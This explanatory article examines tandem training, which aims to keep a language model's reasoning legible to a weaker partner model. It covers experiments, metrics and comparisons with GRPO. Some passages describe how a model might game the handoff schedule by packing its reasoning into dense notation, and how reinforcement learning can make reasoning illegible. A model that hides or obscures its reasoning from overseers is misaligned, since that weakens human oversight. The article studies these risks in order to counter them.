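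Words are much harder to avoid, because the senior can't write fluent English without starting new ones. If a fair coin toss picks the writer of each word, the chance that the senior writes ten particular words in a row is about 1 in 1,000. Jiao and colleagues argue that a word is the largest unit the senior can't easily avoid. They rejected the smallest unit, the token, because changing writers inside words breaks up phrases before they make sense. Their toss can still change the writer after the first token of a word, but at most once per word, unless the word is extremely long.

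Even so, one model could write a long stretch of mathematics alone. TRLVR treats a token as the start of a new word if it begins with a space, as about 53,000 of the 151,000 tokens in the Qwen3 vocabulary do. An expression such as "(8+6)/2=14/2=7" contains no spaces, so whichever model starts it could finish it without another toss. LaTeX, the typesetting code in which models usually write formulas, can continue without spaces for a whole derivation, and computer code can also have long stretches without them.

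Jiao and colleagues therefore made the software toss the coin again after 32 tokens without a new word. They chose 32 because it prevented either model from dominating the text in their early rollouts.

The forced redraw narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Half of the forced tosses leave the same model in control, and 32 tokens are more than enough for all of Julie's problem. In ordinary prose, a toss comes every token or two, so a senior that packs its reasoning into unspaced notation can still keep control for far longer than one that writes in sentences. The schedule therefore gives the senior some incentive to use dense formulas, even though the method is meant to make reasoning easier to follow.

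The tosses also have to be unpredictable. If the junior always wrote every third word, the senior could learn to arrange its sentences so that the junior only had to supply "the" or "of". West and colleagues use random tosses partly to prevent this, and partly so that the junior can continue the senior's text from any point. For the second rollout on each problem, they reuse the first rollout's tosses with heads and tails swapped, which makes the two rollouts less alike.

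A senior can learn to avoid handoffs only during training. Jiao and colleagues can therefore safely use larger units when they test a finished senior. They let the models alternate at each blank line, so each writes about one step of reasoning at a time. They consider this closer to how models, or a model and a person, would share work in practice.

### Dropout, distillation and working alone

West and colleagues compare tandem training to dropout, a common technique for training neural networks. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any few of them. Tandem training switches off the whole senior for a word or more, so the senior can't depend on finishing what it has started.

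Tandem training differs from dropout in what replaces the missing part. Dropout sets a unit's output to zero, whereas tandem training replaces the silenced senior with a junior model that has its own vocabulary, skills and mistakes. The senior can therefore adapt to its particular junior's habits, as the chess engines adapted to Maia's.

Distillation is more similar to tandem training because it also involves a strong model and a weak one. In distillation, the strong model usually stays fixed while the weak one learns to reproduce its output. In tandem training, the weak model stays fixed and the strong one learns. The senior also doesn't have to write what the junior would have written, at least when the junior's words are masked. A junior might never add the two prices before dividing on its own, but it can still divide 14 by 2 once the senior has added them. As an alternative, Jiao and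 colleagues tried an explicit penalty for differing from the junior, which would discourage the senior from adding the prices whenever the junior gave that step a low probability.

The junior, like dropout, is used only during training, and afterwards the senior writes its solutions alone. Keeping the junior would mean running a second model and letting it write half of every answer, which would usually lose some of the senior's extra skill. The joint rollouts are meant to change how the senior writes, so that another model or a person could take over if needed.

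Working alone is also a change for the senior, because it then writes all of the text itself. Throughout training, the junior wrote about half of the text that the senior was continuing, and the senior may have written plainly partly because the junior's words were plain. Researchers therefore have to check whether the senior still writes in the junior's style when alone, as well as whether it still gets the answers right.

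## What did the first experiment on language models show?

To test whether tandem training changes how a language model writes, West and colleagues needed a senior with a habit that its junior lacked and that a program could count. They used a model trained on GSM8K, the collection of word problems that includes Julie's salad. The model used a special notation in 99% of its answers, but stopped using it entirely within 20 updates of tandem training. West and colleagues released the first version of the paper in October 2025 and presented it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

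It is harder to establish why the notation disappeared. It may have disappeared because the junior had difficulty continuing from it, but the training also taught the senior to copy the junior's words.

### Jargon that a program can count

For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write the GSM8K problems, of which 7,473 are now used for training and 1,319 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model, with 6 billion parameters, to give only the final answer instead of writing out the steps first, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

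The solutions in the collection repeat calculations in double angle brackets after the equals sign, so Julie's total appears as "8 + 6 = «8+6=14»14". Cobbe and colleagues added the brackets because their models kept making arithmetic mistakes. When a model opened a pair of brackets during a test, a calculator could supply the result. A model trained on these solutions will write the brackets even when no calculator is attached, while a general model normally won't, so West and colleagues treat the brackets as jargon.

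Their senior was a specialist of this kind, built from Llama-2-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) had introduced that model family more than two years earlier. Neural Magic's model card, *Llama 2 7b gsm8k*, describes two passes of further training on GSM8K and gives an accuracy of 35.5%. West and colleagues measured 39%, perhaps because they prompted or scored the model differently.

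The junior was the general chat version of Llama-2-7b. It had no special training on GSM8K, so its prompt included instructions and two worked examples in plain arithmetic. It solved 24% of the test problems in English. West and colleagues also translated the questions and prompts into German, French, Bulgarian and Serbian, and the junior's accuracy was lowest in Serbian, at 12%.

The translations provided a second kind of jargon, the senior's own language. To measure it, a program estimated the language of each eight-token stretch, then averaged the estimates over the answer. The stretches had to be short because many answers mixed languages.

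| Setting | Senior | Junior | Jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Specialist, in English | Chat model, in English | Brackets |
| Skill and language | Specialist, in English | Chat model, in one of the four other languages | Brackets and English |
| Language | Chat model, in any of the five languages | Chat model, in a different language | The senior's starting language |

Each senior went through the training problems once, which took roughly 100 updates. West and colleagues saved a copy of the senior every ten updates and ran each copy on the test problems without the junior.

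### Notation first, then language

In the skill setting, the share of answers with brackets fell from 99% to 0% within 20 updates, which took the pair only about 3,000 rollouts. The senior's accuracy had fallen from 39% to 33% by then and later settled at about 30%, still above the junior's 24%.

The drop to zero looks more sudden than the change in the model probably was. During training, the software sampled each token, but in the tests it always took the most probable one, so a small change in probability could have a large effect on the output. If the probability that the senior opened a bracket after an equals sign fell from 51% to 49%, and it otherwise wrote the plain number, brackets would go from appearing after every equals sign to appearing after none. The 0% result therefore means that brackets were no longer the most probable option, though the senior may still have been able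 to produce them.

The brackets disappeared just as fast when the junior worked in another language, but the senior took longer to stop using English. It had switched completely to German, French or Serbian within 50 updates, and to Bulgarian within 80. Its accuracy stayed significantly above the junior's throughout, but could fall substantially. With a French junior, the senior's accuracy ended up between 22% and 24%.

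After training with a French junior, the senior answered English test questions in French, even with no junior present. By the experiment's standard this is a success, because its partner used French. But a person who reads only English could follow the senior more easily before the training.

### A detour through English

In the language setting, the senior and junior started with the same weights and differed only in their prompts. The senior typically switched to the junior's language within 20 updates. A senior that started in German with a French junior, for example, was writing in English at around update 10 before switching to French, though neither prompt had told it to use English.

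West and colleagues looked through the training rollouts to find out why. Early on, a solution often began as a mixture of the two languages, because the model writing it could change at any word. This seemed to confuse both models, and they would switch to English partway through. Solutions that switched succeeded more often, so training made the senior more likely to write English.

English was a natural language for the models to fall back on. It made up 89.70% of Llama 2's training text, while German made up 0.17%, according to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?* A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and normally only the last layer produces a prediction. Wendler and colleagues also read out predictions from the earlier layers. When the task was to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers favored "flower",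 and the Chinese word took over only near the end. They suggest that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, but they don't conclude that the model translates everything into English first.

West and colleagues had noticed the same tendency while preparing the prompts. Llama 2 slipped into English less often when one of its worked examples paired an English question with an answer in the intended language, so they included such an example in every non-English prompt.

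The English stage ended because the junior's weights were fixed, so it kept writing in its own language, especially at the start of a solution. If that language was French, a senior that had become more likely to write in English still had to continue text containing French words. Over the following updates, the senior switched to French too.

In this setting, the senior's accuracy moved towards the junior's. Seniors that had been weaker than their juniors caught up, and those that had been stronger tended to get worse, though never worse than the junior. Because the models started from the same weights, this probably had more to do with language than with mathematical skill. A model that learns to answer in English instead of Serbian is using the language it handles best.

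### The same training without a junior

To check that the junior was responsible for the missing brackets, West and colleagues trained the specialist with the same algorithm on rollouts that it wrote alone. The brackets stayed in 99% of its answers at every checkpoint, so the algorithm alone did not remove them.

This run also helps explain the loss of accuracy, since the specialist fell from 40% to 34% with no partner to adapt to. West and colleagues suspect that the cause was the rule that discarded every wrong rollout. Under that rule, the senior learns only from problems that it or the pair can already solve. These are mostly easy, so it gradually adapts to easy problems, while the test still includes the usual mix. The rule can account for much of the loss in the skill setting but perhaps not all of it, since accuracy there fell by about nine points rather than six. With 1,319 test problems,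 that three-point difference is too small to show whether something else contributed.

During peer review, West and colleagues added the runs that penalized wrong rollouts and gave the junior's tokens less weight. To choose the weights, they trained seniors with various weights on 90% of the training problems, had each one solve the remaining 10% together with its junior, and kept the weights that gave the highest joint accuracy. They didn't look at the jargon when choosing because, in real use, nobody would know in advance which habits to count.

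| | Original runs | Runs with the chosen weights |
|---|---|---|
| English junior | About 30% | About 40% |
| French junior | 22–24% | Above 30% |

The table gives the senior's accuracy when working alone, late in training. All the jargon still disappeared, so most of the accuracy loss in the original runs was avoidable. West and colleagues call these runs preliminary and tried only the two pairings shown. The chosen seniors combined both changes, so the improvement can't be credited to either one alone.

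### Copying the junior

The control removed the junior's handoffs and the junior's words at once. The main runs also trained the senior on the junior's words, which never included brackets, so the senior could have lost its bracket notation by copying, even if the notation had never caused a joint solution to fail. The control was also unlikely to lose the brackets for any reason, because nearly all the specialist's own answers contained them, which left hardly any plain text for the training to strengthen.

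A simplified calculation shows how much copying could matter. Suppose that after "8 + 6 =" a model can either open the brackets or write a plain 14. The senior opens them with probability s. The pair goes on to solve the problem with probability P after a plain 14, and with probability B after the brackets. Training on correct rollouts pushes the senior towards the plain 14 in two ways:

- **Copying:** when the junior wrote the 14, the update makes the senior more likely to write it too. The strength of this push is s × P.
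- **Success:** when the senior made the choice, the update favors the option that succeeds more often. The strength of this push is s(1 − s) × (P − B), the same expression as for the plain and jargon steps in the previous section.

If the brackets did no harm, P and B would be equal and the second push would be zero, but the first would continue until the brackets were gone. Even when the brackets do harm the pair, the second push can't exceed the first, because 1 − s is at most 1 and P − B is at most P.

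The success rates in the table below are invented: 40% after a plain 14 and 30% after brackets. For the later runs, the table uses the weights that West and colleagues chose for the English junior, which are 0.2 for the junior's tokens and −0.5 for wrong rollouts.

| | Push from copying | Push from success |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs, brackets 99% likely | 0.396 | 0.001 |
| Main runs, brackets 50% likely | 0.200 | 0.025 |
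| Later runs, brackets 99% likely | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Later runs, brackets 50% likely | 0.010 | 0.038 |

At the start of the main runs, copying is about 400 times as strong as success. The true gap is probably smaller, because the senior may have used fewer brackets when continuing the junior's plain text. But the gap is still wide enough that the main runs provide little evidence about whether the junior had trouble with the notation.

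The later runs are better evidence because they weaken the effect of copying. They give the junior's tokens less weight, and they penalize failure, which makes the junior's words in wrong rollouts less likely. With these success rates, copying still has a larger effect than success at first, but success has the larger effect well before the brackets are gone. If the pair solved fewer than one problem in three, copying would even favor the brackets. The real success rates could be above or below that, so the later runs reduce the problem without removing it.

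The switch to the junior's language has the same two explanations. A senior trained on text that is half French will learn to write French, whether or not French helps the pair. The senior's temporary switch to English is harder to explain by copying alone, since English was not the junior's usual language. West and colleagues think the senior switched because English solutions succeeded more often. But the senior was also training on rollouts that had drifted into English, and some of the English in them came from the junior.

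Two more runs would help separate the explanations. One would give the junior's words no weight, so that the senior couldn't copy them directly. The other would keep that weight but train on every joint rollout, whether or not it succeeded. If the brackets disappeared only in the first run, the handoffs would be the better explanation. The TRLVR runs by Jiao and colleagues also gave the junior's words no weight, but their senior began as a copy of its junior, so it had no existing jargon to lose.

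### Easy jargon and a weak senior

The brackets are a mild form of illegibility. They repeat a calculation already on the page, and anyone who can follow "8 + 6 = 14" can skip them. Removing them doesn't change the reasoning, so the experiment didn't test a change as deep as replacing a proof that uses generating functions with a proof by induction.

Language models are good at continuing a pattern in the text before them, so the brackets may not have confused the junior. West and colleagues write that the junior does not understand the brackets, but they didn't compare how often the pair succeeded with and without them.

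The main results also omit the takeover test that motivates the method. West and colleagues tested the trained seniors alone, measuring accuracy and jargon. They used joint accuracy only when choosing the weights for the later runs. They did not ask people whether the solutions had become easier to follow.

Finally, the senior was a small model that failed most of the problems both before and after training. It had already seen the training problems and their solutions when Neural Magic prepared it, and more practice on them didn't improve it. Even the best tandem run only kept its accuracy at about the starting level. Tandem training is meant to address the worry that reinforcement learning makes models both more capable and harder to follow, but reinforcement learning did neither in this experiment. To test whether the method addresses that worry, the senior has to learn to solve problems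 it couldn't solve before.

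## Does it work with current reinforcement learning on hard mathematics?

Jiao and colleagues took up a question the GSM8K study had left open. They used GRPO to make a senior better at competition mathematics, then tested whether its starting model could still work with it. They published the results in June 2026, calling the method TRL, and renamed it TRLVR in a later revision.

The senior trained with TRLVR solved about as many problems alone as a model trained with ordinary GRPO, and almost as many when its untrained partner wrote half of the steps. Its text was also slightly easier for the partner to predict than the GRPO model's. But the evidence comes from one small model and apparently a single training run of each method. The GRPO model also never became very hard to follow, so TRLVR had only a mild problem to correct.

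### One starting model, two kinds of rollout

The senior and the junior both started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, so any later difference between them came from the senior's training.

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 problems from past olympiads and other contests. Jiao and colleagues set aside 1,000 of them as a validation set for choosing when to stop training. The answer-checking program accepted equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Each training step used 16 problems with eight rollouts each, 128 in all.

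For the baseline, Jiao and colleagues trained another copy of the same model with the same data and GRPO settings, but this copy wrote all of its rollouts alone. Neither run included GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model; they tested that penalty separately. Omitting it is now common practice. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025), a paper on a different training method, also omits it and cites other recent work that does the same.

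They then tested the finished models on four sets of problems that were not in the training data.

| Test set | Problems |
|---|---|
| AMC (American Mathematics Competitions), 2023–2025 | 121 |
| AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination), 2024–2026 | 90 |
| Minerva Math | 272 |
| OlympiadBench | 581 |

Each main score is the unweighted average of the scores on the four sets, so one AIME problem counts more than six times as much as one OlympiadBench problem.

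Most of the scores are pass@4, the chance that at least one of four solutions is correct. The models wrote eight solutions to each problem, which gives a steadier estimate than writing four. If two of the eight are correct, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four miss both, so the problem's pass@4 is 55/70, or about 79%.

### Alone and with the junior

Each senior first solved the problems alone. It then solved them with the junior, and the two models swapped at every blank line.

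| | Alone, pass@4 | With handoffs, pass@4 | Handoff robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.56% ± 2.1 | 52.40% ± 2.3 | 94.3% |
| TRLVR | 54.85% ± 2.1 | 54.74% ± 2.4 | 99.8% |

Handoff robustness is the second score divided by the first:

- GRPO: 52.40 / 55.56 = 0.943
- TRLVR: 54.74 / 54.85 = 0.998

The GRPO senior lost 3.16 points when it had to share the work, and the TRLVR senior lost 0.11. Jiao and colleagues call this kind of loss a communication tax and cite *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), which found it in much stronger models. That study had pairs of models solve mazes together. When OpenAI's o3 worked with a weaker model, the pair fell short of o3's usual performance, even though o3 could veto its partner's bad moves. With GPT-4.1-mini as the partner, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. In one exchange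 that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's format and skipped its usual, more careful step of first agreeing on the whole map.

High handoff robustness is useful only if the senior has also improved. A senior that had learned nothing would still be identical to the junior, so swapping the two would change nothing and the ratio would be 100%. The TRLVR senior's solo score therefore matters as much as its 99.8% handoff robustness, and that solo score was within a point of the GRPO senior's.

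### How firm is the lead?

With handoffs, TRLVR scores 2.34 points higher than GRPO, a lead about as large as the standard error on either score. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.3 points, and the lead could easily be chance. But both seniors faced the same problems, and much of the uncertainty comes from which problems happen to be in the test, which affects both scores alike.

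Jiao and colleagues therefore also compared the seniors problem by problem. On AMC, AIME and Minerva Math together, TRLVR led by 1.88 points at pass@4, with a p-value of 0.010, meaning that a lead at least that large would occur about once in 100 tests if the seniors were equally good. TRLVR also had statistically significant leads at pass@1, pass@2 and pass@8.

These tests are more favorable to TRLVR than they look. They are one-sided, so they count only differences in TRLVR's favor. A two-sided test would double the p-values, to 0.020 at pass@4 and 0.068 at pass@8, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests also leave out OlympiadBench, which has more than half of the test problems. The results for the four values of k all come from the same solutions, so their agreement adds little evidence.

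In a further check, a coin toss at each blank line decided which model wrote the next step. With eight attempts at each problem, TRLVR led at pass@8 by 1.6 points (58.1% against 56.5%), compared with 3.1 points under strict alternation. Pass@8 here is the share of problems solved at least once, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of problems.

| Test set | GRPO | TRLVR | Extra problems solved |
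|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 78.5% | 80.2% | 2 |
| AIME | 38.9% | 42.2% | 3 |
| Minerva Math | 44.5% | 44.9% | 1 |
| OlympiadBench | 64.0% | 65.1% | 6 |

TRLVR was ahead on all four sets, but only by 12 problems out of 1,064. Jiao and colleagues expected a smaller lead under random tosses, because the senior writes more of some solutions than of others and a problem counts as solved if any of the eight attempts works. They regard strict alternation as the harder test.

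None of these calculations measures how much the scores would change if Jiao and colleagues trained the models again with a different random seed, which fixes the order of the data and the sampling. Other papers give a rough idea. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a different model with GRPO from three seeds, and its AIME scores at pass@4 were 17.6%, 18.5% and 18.9%. Compared with standard GRPO, the paper's own variant scored 1.3 points higher with one seed, the same with another and 1.0 point lower with the third. In *Beyond Alignment* (2026), three runs of another method scored between 53.3% and 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difference of one problem.

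An average over four test sets should vary less between seeds than a score on AIME alone. TRLVR's 2.34-point lead with handoffs would be rather large for a difference caused by the seed, though a second run would be better evidence than this reasoning. When working alone, TRLVR trailed GRPO by 0.71 points, which a new seed could easily change.

### What the junior expects to read

Jiao and colleagues also measured whether the senior's text had become more predictable to the junior. They took solutions that the senior had written alone and recorded the probability that the junior assigned to each token, given the text before it. The token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. It is 0.105 nats for a probability of 90%, 0.693 for 50%, and zero for 100%. The average surprisal over all tokens is the junior's cross-entropy on the text.

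The average negative log-probability per token was 0.129 nats for the GRPO senior and 0.118 for the TRLVR senior, or 8.6% lower. These averages correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 88% and 89% per token, respectively. Both are high because so much of a mathematical solution is nearly determined by the text before it, like the "14" after "8 + 6 =".

The difference was largest on Minerva Math, at 17%, and essentially zero on AIME, even though TRLVR gained most on AIME in the handoff tests. This mismatch may be due to chance, since the AIME set has only 90 problems, but it is a reason not to assume that the text a junior can predict is the same as the text it can continue.

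A related measure, the overlap, compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token at each position, not only the one the senior wrote. It takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each token and adds these up. If the senior gives 0.9 to "14" and 0.1 to "16", while the junior gives 0.7 to "14", 0.2 to "16" and 0.1 to "15", the overlap is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Two identical models would score 1.

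The average overlap was 95.69% for GRPO and 97.19% for TRLVR. If the software matched the two models' random choices as closely as possible, the senior and junior would write different tokens about once every 23 tokens with GRPO and about once every 36 with TRLVR.

The last measure compares the models' vocabulary, regardless of token order. Jiao and colleagues counted how often each model used each token across all its solutions, then compared the frequencies using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. The TRLVR senior's divergence from the junior was 37% lower than the GRPO senior's, and it was lower for both common and rare tokens.

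They also report that 91% of the tokens whose frequency GRPO had changed most were closer to the junior's frequency under TRLVR. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because tokens chosen for being extreme in the GRPO run would tend to be less extreme in almost any other run. The 37% doesn't have this problem, because it covers the whole vocabulary.

The GRPO senior came to overuse report-style formatting, such as headings, bold labels and horizontal rules. The TRLVR senior used more phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "That is" and "This gives". GRPO training made some of these phrases less common than in the junior's writing, while TRLVR kept them close to the junior's rate. Jiao and colleagues suggest that connecting phrases help another model continue from the text.

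### Is the text just blander?

A senior could lower its junior's surprise by writing text that any model could predict. To check for this, Jiao and colleagues also measured how surprising each senior's text was to the senior itself.

| | Junior's cross-entropy | Senior's own cross-entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.1294 | 0.0636 | 0.0658 |
| TRLVR | 0.1183 | 0.0882 | 0.0300 |

The TRLVR senior's text was more predictable to the junior than the GRPO senior's, but less predictable to the senior that wrote it, so blandness can't be the explanation. The GRPO senior seems to have concentrated its probability on a narrower set of continuations, while TRLVR left its senior's uncertainty closer to the junior's. Under TRLVR, the junior's surprise was 8.6% lower, and the gap between the junior's surprise and the senior's was 54% smaller.

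Jiao and colleagues also tested whether correct solutions were more predictable to the junior than incorrect ones. On problems that a senior had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, the junior's surprise was 0.0053 nats lower for correct solutions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0026 to 0.0079. For the GRPO senior alone, the interval included zero. The difference is small and, as they point out, doesn't show that the junior understood the solutions.

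### Steps that lean on earlier steps

The average doesn't show where the junior's surprise fell. Jiao and colleagues collected 2,532 solutions to AMC and AIME problems, split them into steps at the blank lines, and sorted the steps by whether they were self-contained. A step is self-contained if a reader can tell what it is doing without seeing anything else. "So L=3 works" is not self-contained, because only the earlier text explains what L is and what 3 has to satisfy.

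A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, sorted the steps. It received each step alone, without the problem, the rest of the solution, or any indication of which model had written the step. As a cruder alternative, a program counted a step as dependent on earlier text if it started with one of ten words, such as "so", "thus" or "this", or ended in a colon.

For each step, they then gave the junior the problem and all the preceding text, and measured its surprisal at the step's opening. The table shows the junior's surprisal under TRLVR minus its surprisal under GRPO, in nats.

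| Sorting method | Self-contained steps | Steps that rely on earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +0.002 | −0.071 |
| Word list | +0.006 | −0.067 |

Nearly all the improvement was in the steps that rely on earlier text. The two methods classified more than a quarter of the steps differently and still gave almost the same result, so the result probably doesn't depend on exactly how the steps are classified. The TRLVR senior also wrote slightly fewer steps that rely on earlier text, 33.5% against 35.5% by the larger model's count, but that can't account for the lower surprise within those steps.

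One would hope to find an effect here, because a junior that takes over at a blank line has to pick up a half-finished argument and could most easily lose track of steps that depend on earlier ones. But part of the improvement may come merely from familiar wording. Many of these steps open with a connecting word, and TRLVR had kept the senior's use of some connecting phrases close to the junior's, so the junior may now see "This gives" where it would have written the same words. Jiao and colleagues call the analysis a descriptive case study and don't claim to have found the cause.

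### A penalty in place of a partner

A simpler way to keep the senior close to the junior would be to penalize the senior for moving away. GRPO's usual drift penalty does this here, because its reference model is the same model as the junior. Jiao and colleagues trained two more seniors with the penalty but without tandem rollouts.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each token, the software takes the logarithm of the senior's probability divided by the junior's, and averages it over the tokens that the senior might choose. Suppose that on the salad problem the senior starts by adding the two prices with probability 0.9 and by dividing the first price with probability 0.1, while the junior has these the other way round. The divergence is

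0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats.

The training algorithm multiplies this by a coefficient, β, and adds the result to the quantity that training minimizes. Jiao and colleagues used β values of 0.001, the training software's documented default, and 0.1. The table also includes the GRPO senior after 120 training steps, which is where they stopped TRLVR. The main GRPO senior had trained for 200 steps.

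| | Alone, pass@4 | With handoffs, pass@4 | Handoff robustness | Junior's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 200 steps | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, 120 steps | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Penalty, β = 0.001 | 55.24% | 52.09% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| TRLVR, 120 steps | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

The weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, changed almost nothing. The coefficient multiplies roughly the gap between the junior's cross-entropy on the senior's text and the senior's own. For the GRPO senior, this gap was about 0.066 nats per token, so the penalty was far too small to matter next to advantages that are often close to 1.

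The strong penalty made the text more predictable, but it lowered the senior's solo accuracy by more than five points. This senior's handoff robustness was 98.0%, yet its accuracy with handoffs was the lowest in the table, so the ratio should be read alongside the solo score. Stopping GRPO at 120 steps gave the same cross-entropy and better accuracy, both alone and with the junior.

A penalty measures how far the senior's choice differs from the junior's, whether or not the difference matters. The software applies it to solutions that the senior writes alone, so training never shows what the junior would have done next. In a tandem rollout, the junior writes what comes next and the reward reflects the result. The two methods can therefore favor different choices at the same step.

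| | Junior can continue from the step | Junior goes wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior and junior differ a lot | Only the penalty discourages it | Both discourage it |
| Senior and junior hardly differ | Neither discourages it | Only tandem rollouts discourage it |

Adding the two prices first belongs in the top left, because the junior can finish from there. A hypothetical example for the bottom right is a cramped layout for sums that both models tend to use and that often causes the junior to make mistakes. A penalty can't discourage this layout because the models don't differ on it, but tandem rollouts can, because joint solutions that use it fail more often.

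The argument explains why the methods could differ, but the experiment only partly tests it. Jiao and colleagues tried two penalty strengths a factor of 100 apart, one too weak to matter and the other strong enough to do harm. A value between them might keep more of the accuracy and still improve the handoffs. In the first version of the paper, they argued that no amount of tuning could make the penalty work, but in the latest version they limit their claim to the two strengths they tried.

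### Twice the work per step

In a tandem rollout, both models process every token. Jiao and colleagues' first version, built on standard software, ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor after 512 tokens and was about four times slower than generating text with one model. They then built both models into vLLM, a program for generating text quickly, so that each model stores its own record of the text so far and doesn't have to reprocess it at a handoff. This version ran at about half the speed of a single model, which is about the best one can expect when the two run one after the other.

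Training took 9.4 hours to reach the chosen TRLVR model and 7.8 hours to reach the chosen GRPO model. The totals are close only because the TRLVR run stopped earlier. Each step took about 4.7 minutes with TRLVR and about 2.3 with GRPO, so 200 steps of TRLVR would have taken nearly 16 hours. The extra time is needed only during training, not when the trained model is used.

Jiao and colleagues used the validation problems to choose when to stop training each model. They picked the TRLVR model that did best with its junior and the GRPO model that did best alone. Each choice suits the method's aim, but TRLVR gets an advantage in the handoff comparison because they didn't look for the GRPO model that worked best with a partner. Stopping GRPO at 120 steps would not have helped it, because its handoff score was lower then.

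### Less training or better training?

The different stopping points also complicate the legibility comparison. The GRPO senior's text became harder for the junior to predict, rising from 0.114 nats after 120 steps to 0.129 after 200. TRLVR training stopped after 120 steps, when the figure for its senior was 0.118. After the same number of steps, the ordinary GRPO senior's text was therefore slightly more legible to the junior than the TRLVR senior's. TRLVR had also learned from fewer tokens, because the update skipped the junior's half of each rollout.

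Jiao and colleagues reply that TRLVR offers a better trade-off between accuracy and legibility, since the GRPO model at 120 steps was also less accurate. A rough calculation supports them. The two GRPO models have solo accuracies of 53.14% and 55.56%, with cross-entropies of 0.114 and 0.129 nats. Linear interpolation between them gives a cross-entropy of about 0.125 at TRLVR's solo accuracy of 54.85%. TRLVR's is 0.118, so about 60% of its advantage in predictability remains after allowing for the shorter training. But this is weak evidence, because the solo scores have standard errors of about two points, nearly as large as the 2.4-point gap between the GRPO models.

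The same comparison favors TRLVR much more on handoffs. A GRPO model at that point on the line would score about 51.9% with the junior, and TRLVR scored 54.7%. Stopping GRPO earlier made its solutions more predictable but didn't make the pair more successful. The evidence is better for TRLVR's improvement in handoffs, which tandem training directly rewards, than for its improvement in predictability.

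### A baseline that had hardly strayed

The GRPO senior was still very close to the junior after training. Their probabilities overlapped by more than 95%, and letting the junior take over every other step lowered the score by about three points. Training had mostly added more headings and bold type to the senior's writing, which a person might well find helpful. GPT-6 Astra's private algebra and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of languages are much further from ordinary prose.

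Short training is one likely reason. At 16 problems a step, 200 steps cover 3,200 problems, less than a tenth of the training set. The seniors also learned from rollouts sampled at a fairly low temperature, 0.6. A lower temperature makes a model pick low-probability tokens less often, so odd habits have fewer chances to appear and be rewarded.

Training on mathematics can produce stranger writing. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports experiments on smaller models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. Several training set-ups, especially those with high temperatures, produced accurate models whose reasoning contained nonsensical tokens, and some of the same tokens appeared in separate runs. Most of these texts still included a short, legible piece of reasoning that solved the problem, so the researchers doubt that the models had learned a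 code. A junior might ignore the nonsense, and tandem training would then put little pressure on the senior to remove it.

The pairing was also an easy one, because the junior was an earlier version of the senior, with the same vocabulary, style and habits. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) cut off solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, and had smaller models finish them. On a set of competition problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached between 42% and 50% accuracy, depending on where the solution was cut, while a Google Gemma model with 1 billion parameters reached between 36% and 42%. *Reasoning Relay* attributes the difference to the shared Llama family, but the Gemma model's smaller size may explain as much of it.

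A harder test would add a frozen junior model from another model family to one of the high-temperature set-ups that produced nonsense. It could run at about the same scale as the original experiment, which used two graphics processors. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test or an independent replication of the original experiment.

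## Does legible reasoning cost capability?

The TRLVR senior finished within a point of the GRPO senior when each worked alone. The gap was much larger in an earlier attempt to train for legibility. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. The larger model became more accurate than it was at the start, but it stayed well behind one trained only to get the answer right. They called this gap a legibility tax, a term that Jan Leike, one of the team, had used in 2022.

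The tax is the capability a model loses when it is trained to be legible as well as correct:

tax = accuracy after training for correctness alone − accuracy after training for both

If the result is negative, the legibility training helped.

### What a fair comparison needs

The two models in the formula should start from the same weights and learn from the same problems. Comparing existing models isn't enough. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found a weak negative correlation (−0.39) across 12 models between accuracy and how much their partial reasoning helps weaker models. But those models differ in size, data and training, any of which could explain the correlation.

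The models should also get the same amount of computation, which is hard to arrange. Whether TRLVR shows a tax depends on what the experimenter holds equal. When each run stopped at its best point, TRLVR trailed GRPO by 0.7 points. When both stopped after 120 steps, TRLVR led by 1.7 points, but each of its steps took about twice as long.

Testing whether legible reasoning reduces capability requires hard problems, since two models that solve nearly everything will look alike even if one is less capable. The training also has to produce a meaningful gain in legibility. In the TRLVR experiment, ordinary GRPO had barely made the model harder to follow, so a small loss of capability there came with only a small gain in legibility.

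### Helpful and sneaky provers

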